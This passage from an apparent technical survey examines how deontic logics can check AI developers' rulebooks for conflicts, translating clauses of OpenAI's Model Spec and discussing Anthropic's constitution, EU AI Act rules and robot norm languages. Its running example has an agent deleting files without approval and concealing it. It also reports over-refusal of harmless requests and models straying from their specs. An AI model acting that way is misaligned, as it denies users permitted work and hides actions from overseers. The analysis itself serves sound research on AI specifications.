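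Danas and colleagues also tested minimal conflicting sets. Of 28 students who saw one, 22 chose the right repair, although 27 of the 28 blamed a constraint that needed no change. Paid crowd workers, who read the specifications in plain English, did much worse. They had to name the constraint that ruled out a given situation, and the table shows how many succeeded with each kind of help.

| Specification | With a conflicting set | With only the constraints that matter in the given situation |
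|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

So it may help to show the author a concrete situation along with the conflicting rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) does this for social, legal and ethical rules, though in a different logic. Its program finds a situation in which a rule leads to a conflict, adds that situation as a set of facts, and then uses a proof to highlight the rules responsible. For R2 and R5, the situation would be an unapproved deletion of customer records. In *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (2024), the people responsible for such rules found similar diagnoses helpful and also asked for suggested repairs. This is weaker evidence than the Alloy experiments because it relies on those people's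 own judgments, without a comparison group.

Professional engineers have trouble with inconsistencies too. In a study at Bosch, *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 77% of participants rated inconsistencies in formal specifications as hard to understand, including a majority at each level of experience from novice to expert.

Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found in *Applying Cognitive Principles* that in some settings it helps to show users examples that break the constraints alongside examples that satisfy them. A program for rulebooks could easily do the same. After the author adds R6, it could show the privacy-first model as one the new rules allow and the reporting-first model as one they now exclude, and ask whether the author intended this.

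## Can the rules that AI developers write be translated into this logic?

The agent's rules R1 to R6 are short, and their wording already suggests the formulas, but the published rules for large AI models are long documents in ordinary prose. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents "model specs" and notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

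OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude are two well-known sets of rules written by AI developers. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the constitution as a holistic account of Claude's values and the context in which it operates. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, which contain more that can be translated into the logic. OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but most of the clauses translated here come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged.

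### Instructions the assistant cannot follow

In the 2025 text, the assistant should follow all applicable instructions. If it cannot fulfil one of them, it should be explicit about this and then attempt the rest. Write f for "the assistant fulfils the instruction" and n for "it tells the user that it has not". The first duty is O(f). The second requires n, but there are three candidates for its trigger:

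- **¬f**, the assistant does not fulfil the instruction. O(n/¬f) is then a contrary-to-duty rule like R2.
- **□¬f**, it is settled that the assistant does not fulfil it. Together with O(f), this runs into the same trouble as the data-protection case.
- **¬c**, where c means "the assistant is able to fulfil the instruction". The translator also records □(f → c).

OpenAI wrote "cannot", so the third translation is the closest. But O(f) and □(f → c) entail O(c), which means that the assistant ought to be able to do whatever anyone tells it to do. The translator can avoid this by narrowing the first duty to O(f/c), a duty to follow an instruction if the assistant can. This fits OpenAI's text, in which inability is a reason for not following an instruction.

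The two rules are now O(f/c) and O(n/¬c), and neither is a contrary-to-duty rule. An assistant that could have fulfilled the instruction but didn't has broken the first rule, but neither rule requires it to tell the user. A countermodel has three worlds. In the best, the assistant fulfils the instruction; in the second best, it is unable to and says so; in the worst, it is able to but doesn't, and keeps quiet. The developer can close the gap by adding O(n/c ∧ ¬f). This rule and O(n/¬c) together entail O(n/¬f) in all four systems, but O(n/¬f) alone entails neither of them. The current version may also help here because, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it has a new section on human oversight that requires the model to make errors and risks visible.

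The clause ends with the alternative of refusing "if there is no way to proceed". If a translator reads the "or" before it as a free choice, an assistant can comply with the rule by refusing the whole request whenever there is one part it can't do. The "if" suggests that OpenAI meant two rules that apply under different conditions.

### "No exceptions"

An assistant that works on its own must keep to a scope agreed with the user, such as which tools it may use and how much it may spend. If it cannot complete a task within that scope, it should notify the user and seek approval. The rules are O(k) and O(q/¬j), where k means "the assistant keeps to the scope", j means "the task fits within the scope" and q means "the assistant asks for approval". O(k) needs no exception for approved changes, because once the user agrees to a broader scope, k means keeping to the new one.

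OpenAI adds that no exceptions apply, even if an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. This addition is needed in E because O(k) does not entail O(k/¬j), so without the addition, an assistant whose task doesn't fit might be an unmentioned exception.

But "no exceptions" is hard to write down. Taken literally, it means O(k/A) for every trigger A, including ¬k. O(k/¬k) requires the assistant to be within its scope when it is outside it. Axiom Id also gives O(¬k/¬k), so in F axiom D\* yields □k, and the rulebook implies that the assistant never leaves its scope. In E, every duty follows under the trigger ¬k, so no rule about what to do after a breach could have any effect. The translator has to restrict the phrase to triggers that are compatible with staying in scope. This means writing O(k/¬j), a second rule for the case where leaving the scope seems to be in the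 user's interest, and one more for each other trigger in the rulebook that could lead the assistant to leave its scope.

### One "unless" and two verdicts

OpenAI's list of high-risk activities includes hacking, deception and self-modification. These are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". Here h stands for "the assistant carries out a high-risk activity" and a for "applicable instructions authorise it".

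The word "always" suggests a general prohibition with an exception, O(¬h) and P(h/a). The word "unless" suggests a prohibition that covers only unauthorised activities, O(¬h/¬a) and P(h/a). Both are reasonable translations. If the rulebook also allows developers to give such authorisation, P(a), then in G this permission is inconsistent with the first translation but not with the second.

The contradiction comes from axiom RM. If authorising the activity is permitted, O(¬h/a) follows from O(¬h) by RM, and this contradicts P(h/a). F+(CM) lacks RM, and the first translation and P(a) are both true in a model with three worlds. In the first world, the activity is authorised but does not take place. In the second, it is not authorised and does not take place. In the third, it is authorised and takes place. The second world is better than the third, and the first is incomparable with both.

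The exception can also be translated as a duty, O(h/a), because an authorisation often comes as an instruction to carry out the activity, and the assistant should follow applicable instructions. The table gives the verdict for each combination when the rulebook also contains P(a).

| If instructions authorise the activity, the assistant … | Prohibition written as O(¬h) | Prohibition written as O(¬h/¬a) |
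|---|---|---|
| may carry it out: P(h/a) | inconsistent in G only | consistent in all four systems |
| must carry it out: O(h/a) | inconsistent in all four systems | consistent in all four systems |

The lower left cell repeats the prohibited exception, because O(¬h) and O(h/a) entail O(¬a). The choice between the columns depends on how the developer regards authorised high-risk work. For a company that sells security tests, authorised break-ins are ordinary business, and a day with one is as good as a day without, so the narrower prohibition is correct. If the developer considers even authorised self-modification a regrettable last resort, O(¬h) is correct and adding P(a) is the mistake.

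Mowshowitz quotes a clause of the same form from the current version. It is a root-level rule, so users and developers cannot override it. Under it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. If e means "the model treats side effects as real", x means "it has been told otherwise" and m now means "the task looks like a simulation", the translation needs both O(e/¬x) and O(e/m ∧ ¬x). The second formula does not follow from the first in E, although a human reader might consider it a mere reminder. Phrases such as "even when" and "even if" should therefore get their own formula.

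### A plan as a trigger, and a rule about rules

The 2025 text also covers irreversible actions. When the assistant plans one, it should try to limit the damage in case something goes wrong, for example by making a backup first. The plan triggers OpenAI's rule, unlike the earlier rule about recoverable deletions, which came too late once a deletion was settled. If v means "the assistant has planned an irreversible step" and b means "it makes a backup first", the rule is O(b/v). Once the plan exists, v is settled but b is still open, so strong factual detachment yields O(b) while the assistant can still comply.

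Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved the section on side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Each rule in the section therefore has an unwritten exception that a literal translation would miss. The translator should add "the user has not waived this" to each rule's trigger.

Another clause, which says the model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict, has no direct translation because E has no formula for "these two rules conflict". A program would first have to find the conflicting pairs and then add a rule for each pair, requiring inaction when the conditions that trigger both principles are true.

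Two prohibitions seldom conflict, since doing nothing usually complies with both. So the clause matters mainly when a root-level rule requires an action. An example in the 2025 text is the duty to notify the user when a task doesn't fit the scope. Suppose the notice would expose someone's personal data and another root-level rule forbids this. These two rules then have the form of R2 and R5, and if "inaction" means sending no notice, the added rule has the form of R6. But "inaction" might also mean abandoning the task. If two root-level rules each required an action and the model could perform only one, doing nothing would break both.

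### Words that leave the decision open

Much of the Model Spec is harder to translate than this. For example, actions should be "proportionate", and the assistant should make "reasonable assumptions" and ask questions "as appropriate". A translator can use a letter to stand for "the action is proportionate" and write that it is obligatory. The formula is correct, but it doesn't explain what makes an action proportionate. A program can check how this duty fits with other rules, but someone still has to decide in each case whether the action is proportionate.

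Vague words in the trigger A of O(B/A) make it unclear whether the duty applies, while vague words in the content B make it unclear whether the assistant has complied. For example, the assistant should seek approval if a broader scope "would substantially improve results", so two people who disagree about "substantially" disagree about when the duty applies. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, finds similar expressions in the EU's law on AI, such as "strictly necessary", and suggests fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. This handles borderline cases better, but somebody still has to assign the degrees.

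Some vague-looking instructions, such as "the assistant should minimise side effects", can be expressed quite well in E. If side effects are graded as none, minor or serious, this instruction becomes a chain of contrary-to-duty rules: there must be no side effects, and if there are any, they must be minor. A world without side effects ranks above one with minor side effects, which ranks above one with serious side effects.

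Rules that weigh several considerations are much harder to translate. OpenAI mentions trade-offs between side effects, cost, speed and quality. With three grades for each, there are 81 combinations, and a rule such as "minimise side effects" does not determine whether a cheap, fast job with minor side effects is better than an expensive, slow one with none. E can leave the two incomparable, which accurately records what the text leaves open but doesn't help the assistant choose. If the translator instead turns each consideration into a separate duty, the duties conflict in many ordinary tasks. Mowshowitz similarly says that few people would disagree with any one of the five values around which OpenAI organised the new version, but that these values often conflict.

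The text also contains instructions about interpretation. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level one. Someone therefore has to work out that intent and decide which instructions apply before a program can check them.

OpenAI supplements its rules with short sample conversations, labelled as compliant or as violations. A translation into logic could easily omit them, but a developer could use them as test queries. In one, the user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the compliant answer proposes archiving them instead. If the formulas do not permit this answer, or do not forbid the one labelled as a violation, the translation has missed something. The value of these tests depends on the quality of the examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give no guidance for difficult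 cases.

### Why developers leave room for judgement

Developers leave some of these gaps for a reason. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models become more capable and their actions more consequential, they need to understand human intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions, to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. In a passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that takes instructions only literally fails where people need it most, in the cases they "did not fully anticipate".

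The same passage warns against relying too much on judgement, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI also gives a practical reason for rules in the 2025 text. The assistant could in theory derive many default behaviours from general principles, but doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model less predictable.

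Anthropic puts more weight on explanation and gives its intentions and the reasons behind them in its constitution. A reason can help a model in a case nobody foresaw, but most reasons have no place in E. Suppose a developer explains that the agent must report deletions so that people can restore the files. A human reader can infer that a report is less urgent if a backup restores the files automatically. R2 does not contain this information, and adding the reason as another duty, "people must be able to restore the files", does not connect it to R2.

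OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official. Translating even part of such a document into E would be useful to its developer. The pair queries list the situations in which the translated rules leave a conflict open, so the model has to rely on judgement. The developer can then decide whether relying on judgement is acceptable in each situation.

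### Conflicts that appear in models' answers

The best evidence that published specifications contain conflicts comes from an experiment with models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a model to put one value ahead of another. The researchers collected answers from twelve leading language models and looked for scenarios where they disagreed, because models trained on a specification that clearly settles a case should answer alike.

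Answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement as in the others. The researchers found three kinds of fault in the specifications: principles that contradict each other, principles too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones, and ambiguous wording. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which summarises the experiment, adds that the faults include systematic refusals of harmless requests and appear even among models trained on the same specification.

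A "contradiction" here is a clash between two principles in a particular scenario, like the conflict between R2 and R5, so a logical consistency check would miss it. The factor of 5 to 13 compares the rates of violation in two groups of scenarios, so it doesn't measure how many clauses conflict. It supports using disagreement as a warning sign, and the researchers recommend that developers use disagreement to find clauses that need clarification.

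The conflicts already matter during training. *Mind the Gap*, drawing on work by Buyl and colleagues, points out that when principles conflict or leave a case open, human annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over which answer counts as better. The resulting choices shape the model but don't appear in the specification.

Unlike a logical check, comparing models requires no translation, so it can test "proportionate" and "reasonable" as easily as "must not delete". But it covers only the scenarios that someone generates, and it gives no proof. If all the models misinterpret a rule in the same way, they agree and the comparison misses the conflict. Disagreement can also come from training rather than from a conflict in the rules, since the researchers found that different families of models consistently favour different values. The pair queries cover every pair of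 rules on the list and give a proof or a countermodel for each answer, but they can find only conflicts that the translation preserves.

A developer can combine the two methods by taking a scenario in which two rules require incompatible actions, translating both rules, and checking which duty follows when the conditions for both are met. If exactly one follows and the models still disagree, the fault is probably in the training or the translation. If neither follows and the models disagree, the rules have a gap. If neither follows but the models agree, they share a tendency that did not come from these two rules. This last case is easy to overlook because it causes no problem until a new model behaves differently.

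### Translation by people

Lawniczak's analysis of the EU AI Act shows that even a careful human translator has to make many decisions. Lawniczak classified the kinds of statement in the Act after reading the whole text several times. "Shall" usually marks a duty, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" or "is empowered to" a permission.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act contains a contrary-to-duty rule. High-risk AI systems must comply with the Act, and a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must take corrective action. Lawniczak arranges this in Chisholm's pattern. If y stands for "the system complies" and g for "the provider takes corrective action", the sentences are O(y), O(g/¬y), O(¬g/y) and the fact ¬y.

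The third sentence, which forbids corrective action on a compliant system, completes the pattern but has no counterpart in the articles that Lawniczak quotes. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not", which would turn the sentence into the permission P(¬g/y).

The choice between "must not" and "need not" can change the result of a check. The duty in Article 20 depends on what the provider believes, so a closer translation of the second sentence is O(g/z), where z means "the provider has reason to think that the system does not comply". A provider can have good reason to think so and be wrong, in which case y and z are both true. Under "must not", O(g/z) and O(¬g/y) then conflict and neither duty follows, so a program would report an unresolved conflict in the law. Under "need not", there is only one duty, so the program would report no conflict.

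Another example concerns the organisations that certify AI systems. An authority may approve only those that meet certain requirements, and it must investigate if an approved one "no longer" meets them. This duty to investigate is contrary-to-duty if organisations must keep meeting the requirements after approval. But Lawniczak points out that, on a strict reading, they had to meet them only before approval. Falling short later then violates nothing, and the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional duty. E can express it as O(B/A) on either reading, but the translator has to decide whether to add a duty to keep meeting the requirements.

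Lawniczak also encoded parts of the Act in Isabelle/HOL. Standard deontic logic was enough for the prohibitions in Article 5, and Carmo and Jones's logic handled selected contrary-to-duty rules. Sledgehammer and Nitpick worked correctly on both. These are worked examples, so they don't give an error rate. Lawniczak leaves similar experiments with system E to future work.

### Translation by language models

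Translating a long specification by hand would take a lot of work, so a language model is a natural choice for the job. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* tests how much the choice of logic matters when a model does the translation. Its 103 cases each consist of a premise, a conclusion and an explanation in plain English. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the explanation has to show why the doctor ought to give it anyway.

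The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates the premise, explanation and conclusion into a given logic.
2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises do not contradict each other.
3. Automated provers try to derive the conclusion.
4. If they fail, the language model sees the step that failed and revises the explanation. It can do this up to three times.

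The researchers compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic, an Åqvist-style conditional logic and the logic of Carmo and Jones, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). Both models struggled with first-order logic, but they made more syntax errors in the two conditional logics, particularly in cases about ethics and about rules with exceptions.

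The remaining 22% may overstate or understate the rate of translation errors. A case can fail because the original explanation left out a step. A case counts as a success if the provers can derive the conclusion after the model has revised the explanation, even though the formulas might misrepresent the English. To measure translation errors, someone would have to compare the formulas with correct ones or check whether they give the right answers to further queries.

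Two other problems limit what the result implies about rulebooks. Standard deontic logic ranked first even though it cannot express contrary-to-duty rules, and none of the five categories of cases is devoted to such rules. In E, two opposite duties under one trigger would pass the consistency check in step 2, and the resulting explosion could make a worthless explanation count as valid. Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but better syntax would not solve either problem.

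Programs for checking software requirements already combine language models with solvers. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes one in a coding tool. Because a language model may translate the same sentence differently each time, the program requests several translations, and a solver groups those that are logically equivalent. If nearly all fall into one group, the program accepts that translation. If they scatter across many groups, it rejects them all and the sentence needs rewording. If there are a few large groups, it finds a situation in which the two most common translations differ and asks the user which is right. For example, "remove the record" could mean erasing it or hiding it from users while keeping it for audits.

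This would work for E as well, since a program can always determine whether two translations are equivalent. The two versions of the "unless" clause would fall into different groups. In a model that separates them, one of the best worlds contains an authorised high-risk activity, so O(¬h) is false while O(¬h/¬a) is true. The program could then display a question that the author can answer without knowing any logic: "Is an authorised high-risk activity as acceptable as none at all, or is it always a last resort?"

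Kiro's own formulas are less suitable for contrary-to-duty rules because the tool writes each requirement as an ordinary "if". R2 would become u → r, which adds nothing to R1. Some of the older translations of Chisholm's sentences have the same problem.

Kiro considers language models "quite good" at formalising individual requirements but gives no error rate. It also cites a study by researchers at MIT and Airbus that found only weak evidence that language models can formalise requirements. For Kiro, the main difficulty is unwritten background knowledge, such as the fact that a customer cannot cancel an order before placing it. In E, these facts are the □ sentences. Kiro's program prompts the language model for them several times and keeps those that come up often. This filters out occasional mistakes, but not a false statement that the model produces every time.

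Translations can agree and still be wrong. A model may consistently translate "need not" as "must not", and the solver would then put all the translations in a single group despite the error. A second language model or a human reader could check the translations, preferably by answering concrete questions about what the formulas require.

### What the trained model does

Even a perfect translation describes only the text of the rules. R1 to R3 are consistent with an agent that breaks both R1 and R2, so a proof that O(r/u) follows from a rulebook does not show how often the agent reports its deletions.

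Developers acknowledge that their models do not always follow the written rules. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick quotes the same words from the current version. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the company had observed in its models within six months.

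The public text may also differ from the rules a developer uses in training. OpenAI states that the public Model Spec may leave out details, and some of its rules are in separate policies. If the public rules are inconsistent in E, adding the unpublished ones cannot make them consistent, because E is monotonic. But an unpublished rule can contradict a consistent public text or settle a conflict that the text leaves open. An outsider can find such a conflict in the published rules, but only the developer can tell whether the complete rules settle it.

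Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant follows the version it was trained on and ignores earlier and later ones. If a developer rewrites a clause to remove a conflict, models already in use will still have been trained on the old wording. Any check of what those models are supposed to do should therefore use the old version until the developer retrains or replaces them.

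## How do other methods check rules about time, priority and action?

In practice, a developer would want a more detailed rule than R2 ("if the agent deletes files without approval, it must report the deletion"). The rule might require the agent to report every deleted file to the file's owner within an hour, and to give the developer's instructions about reports priority over the user's. Propositional E cannot state this directly, because its letters stand for whole statements and it has no clock times, no names for files or people, and no formula that ranks one rule above another.

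A translator can imitate some of this by adding letters. One letter can stand for "the agent reports within ten minutes" and another for "the agent reports within an hour", and a □ sentence can record that the first implies the second. A rule about every file becomes one rule per file. For 1,000 such rules, Rozplokhas's construction for E gives a bound of 5,007 worlds when we ask whether one further duty follows. A rule about every pair of those 1,000 files needs 499,500 copies. These rules also cover only the files that someone thought of when writing them.

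Priorities are awkward too. The developer can add "and the developer has not said otherwise" to the trigger of every rule from a user, but then has to revise all these triggers whenever the order of authority changes.

### Why "every" costs decidability

First-order logic has variables for objects, so a single formula can express the rule that the agent must report every deleted file. But first-order validity is undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. For any computer program, one can write a formula whose premise describes the program's run step by step and whose conclusion is that the run eventually stops. This formula is valid exactly when the program stops, and Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether a given program stops.

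Adding quantifiers to E causes the same problem, because its formulas without O or □ are then ordinary first-order formulas. Small countermodels are also no longer guaranteed. For example, if every report creates a log file and every log file needs a later report of its own, an agent that complies after one deletion creates infinitely many files.

Ordinary first-order logic becomes decidable if predicates apply to only one object at a time, as in "x is deleted". Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding □ makes this restricted logic undecidable, because ◇(Px ∧ Qy) can stand in for a relation between x and y. A method that allows "every" therefore has to fix a finite list of objects, restrict its rules in some other way, or accept that some checks never end.

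### Rules as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats rules as neither true nor false. It represents R2 as the pair (u, r) and uses ordinary propositional logic only for u and r. The facts are the input, and the duties they trigger are the output.

R1 to R3 become (⊤, ¬u), (u, r) and (¬u, ¬r). Given the input u, the simplest version of the logic applies R1 and R2 and outputs ¬u and r. Stronger versions add reasoning by cases, feed the output back in as input, or do both. When ¬u is fed back in, it contradicts u. This contradiction triggers every rule, and everything becomes obligatory.

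The constrained version, into which Parent translated a simple case of his semantics, drops just enough rules to keep the output consistent with the facts. Any selection that includes R1 outputs ¬u, which contradicts the facts, so R1 is dropped. R2 and R3 remain, and the output is the duty to report. In *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, Alexander Steen gets the matching result for Chisholm's sentences and notes that a violated duty is missing from the output although it is in principle still in force. An auditor would therefore also need the unconstrained output.

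If a report would also expose personal data, R5 applies. There are then two maximal selections, one with R2 and one with R5. Credulous output contains both duties and skeptical output contains no duty about reporting, so the conflict is easy to see. But R1 and R4 produce the same pattern when malware is spreading. In E, R4 prevails without further instructions, whereas input/output logic treats all rules alike until someone ranks them. With a ranking, it can express "obey the developer before the user".

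Steen's program rio does these calculations by calling a SAT solver. It returns a finite list of formulas from which all the duties in force follow, so the user does not have to guess which duty to ask about. For the simplest version, it calls the solver once per rule. Deciding whether a single duty is in the output is coNP-complete without constraints, as in E, but constraints raise the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With constraints, rio must in the worst case test every subset of the rules, which is more than 10¹⁵ subsets for 50 rules. But it starts from the full set, so it finishes early if removing a few rules is enough.

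Steen tried rio on a 2020 dispute in which Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Given nine rules representing the dispute, rio returns a contradiction if no constraints are applied. With constraints, there are three maximal selections, and all they imply about the disputed question is that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodically sound. Ranking the German court's views higher yields a duty not to follow the ruling, and ranking the European court's views higher yields the opposite duty. The result therefore depends on the ranking, which somebody else has to supply. The program is propositional and doesn't yet handle permissions, and a thorough evaluation still needs a larger collection of test problems.

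### Priorities and repairs

Defeasible deontic logic includes the ranking of rules in the rulebook. A duty follows if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite is overridden by a stronger one. When R2 and R5 both apply and neither is stronger, neither duty follows. If the developer declares R5 stronger, the agent must not report. R4 likewise overrides R1 once the developer has declared R4 stronger.

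The logic also has an operator for repairs, which Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo studied in "Logic of Violations" (2006). R1 and R2 become the chain ¬u ⊗ r, which means that the agent must not delete files without approval and, if it does, must report it. A third link could require a human to inspect the log if the agent fails to report. E can express the same duties as separate rules, but doesn't record that the report makes up for the deletion. If the developer repeals R1, O(r/u) stays in an E rulebook, but the whole chain disappears from a defeasible rulebook.

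*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) combines such chains with explicit permissions that act as exceptions to prohibitions. This suits OpenAI's clause, which prohibits high-risk activities unless they are authorised. The developer can write a general prohibition and a stronger permission for authorised cases, instead of choosing between the two translations that gave different verdicts in G.

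Governatori and colleagues report that the time needed grows only linearly with the length of the rulebook. However, the rules can contain only letters and negated letters, and the logic does not reason by cases. Suppose the agent must report deletions of customer files and deletions of staff files, and the log shows only that one of these happened. E derives a duty to report from "one or the other", but defeasible logic does not. Defeasible logic also works from given facts, as does SPINdle, a well-known program for it, so a developer looking for conflicts would have to run it once for each pair of rules, with both triggers as facts.

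Default logic offers another way to write exceptions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) attaches to each rule a list of conditions that block it. One example is the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. R1 could likewise list "malware is spreading" and would then need no ranking against R4. The paper's consequence relation is credulous, so when R2 and R5 clash, each duty has support.

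### Constraints that may be broken at a price

Gupta and colleagues use answer set programs, in which R2 is a constraint that excludes every world with an unapproved deletion and no report. Exceptions use "default negation", which treats a statement as false if nothing proves it, so a rule applies unless the program can prove an exception. The rules can contain variables, so one rule covers every file.

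After a violation, a strict constraint can rule out every world, as happens when the fact u and the constraint for R1 apply to the same world. Gupta and colleagues keep the world of the facts separate from the worlds that the duties describe, and let a program include or exclude particular norms.

Weak constraints are a more direct method, and *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) applies them to puzzles including Chisholm's, Forrester's and the holiday-cottage fence. A solution may break a weak constraint, but each break adds a penalty, and the solver returns a solution with the lowest total penalty. If the agent has deleted files without approval, every solution includes the penalty for breaking R1, and the best solutions contain a report because omitting it would add the penalty for breaking R2. When R2 and R5 clash and have equal penalties, two solutions tie for best.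 The developer can also put constraints on different priority levels, so that no number of broken user rules outweighs one broken developer rule.

Most solvers, such as clingo, first replace each variable with every object on a finite list. This keeps the problem decidable but can make the program very long. If no rule has a disjunctive conclusion, deciding whether the resulting program has a solution is NP-complete. Finding an optimal solution may require solving a series of such problems.

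### Carmo and Jones's logic

Carmo and Jones's logic is closer to E, because its duties depend on a context, which is a set of worlds. Once a deletion is settled, the agent has an actual duty to report it, while an ideal duty not to delete remains and marks the violation.

One axiom of the logic carries a duty over from a context to any narrower context in which the agent can still fulfil it. R2 and R5 therefore both hold when both triggers are true, and their conflict is visible at once. The same axiom carries R1 over to malware outbreaks, where it clashes with R4, so exceptions also show up as conflicts.

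Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that the axiom has a stranger effect in the most recent version of the system. His example is an exam: a student who does not get an A ought to get a C, even if a B is possible. For the agent, take four outcomes, from best to worst:

- **A:** it deletes nothing.
- **B:** it deletes one temporary file.
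- **C:** it deletes a whole folder and reports it.
- **D:** it deletes a whole folder and keeps quiet.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Given A or B, it ought to be A (premise).
2. Given C or D, it ought to be C (premise).
3. In each of these two contexts, it ought to be "A or C", since the added outcome is impossible there.
4. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", because what is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union.
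5. Given B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", because the duty carries over to the narrower context.
6. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C, because A is no longer possible.

An agent that has to delete something therefore ought to delete the whole folder, although deleting one temporary file is better. E blocks step 5. If we rank the outcomes in the order given, both premises are true, but B is the best outcome among B, C and D. This ranking also meets the conditions of G.

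The 1997 version has worse problems. Kjos-Hanssen proves that once somebody has violated a duty, anything still possible becomes obligatory. He also shows that every finite model of that version has either no duties, only duties that nobody can violate, or a single forbidden world. If the agent can delete files with or without reporting it, R1 forbids at least two worlds, so no finite model can contain R1 and both possibilities. Kjos-Hanssen checked all his results in the proof assistant Lean. Carmo and Jones published a decidability proof for one version of their logic in 2013, and Lawniczak's work on the EU AI Act shows that the logic can run in Isabelle/HOL.

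### Duties that actions create

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) attaches duties to actions. The situation calculus is a first-order language in which every situation results from a sequence of actions, each with a time. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked, and the duty lasts until some action ends it. Similarly, deleting a file could create a duty to report that file. To find out which duties hold after a series of actions, the method works backwards through the actions until the question concerns only the initial situation.

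This describes well how duties begin and end. But Kalala and colleagues deliberately drop the ranking of situations that earlier work in this language used, and define obligation as standard deontic logic does. Under that definition, two opposite duties leave no acceptable situation, so everything becomes obligatory.

### Timed rules for robots and other agents

The closest existing practice to checking an AI system's rulebook comes from research on SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for autonomous systems. The rule language resembles English, so that lawyers, ethicists and doctors can use it. A rule names an event, a response, often a deadline, and any exceptions. R2 could read:

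`when UnapprovedDeletion then Report within 60 minutes unless exposesPersonalData then AlertOfficer within 60 minutes`

If a rule has several "unless" clauses, the last one whose condition is true prevails. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. In earlier formalisations, "unless" was translated as an inclusive "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. The proposed remedy is to nest each exception inside the one before. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into classical logic and runs them as logic programs to work out what a robot must do given its observations.

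*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* defines five faults in terms of traces, which are timed records of events and measurements. The table applies these definitions to the file-deleting agent.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | no trace that obeys all the rules ever triggers this rule | R4, if R1 has no exception |
| Situational conflict | in some situation, the agent can no longer avoid breaking a rule | R2 and R5, when both apply |
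| Redundancy | the other rules already imply this rule | "report within two hours" beside "report within one hour" |
| Restrictiveness | the rules exclude something the agent needs to do | it can never erase data that the law tells it to erase |
| Insufficiency | the rules allow a known harm | it can obey every rule and still delete the backups |

A program called LEGOS-SLEEC translates each question about the rules into a first-order logic whose variables range over events. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, it negates that rule, keeps the others and checks whether any trace satisfies the result (*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, 2024). If none does, the rule is redundant. The logic as a whole is undecidable, and the test for situational conflicts is incomplete because it finds only conflicts in which other rules block a response.

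*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a conflict that depends on timing. A care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If its user falls and does not agree to a call, it must not call for four minutes. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot must call by minute three but must not call before minute four. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict. The example also has a restrictiveness fault, because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot could never call for help after such a fall. The repair limits the ban to users who respond, so the robot needs a way to tell whether they do.

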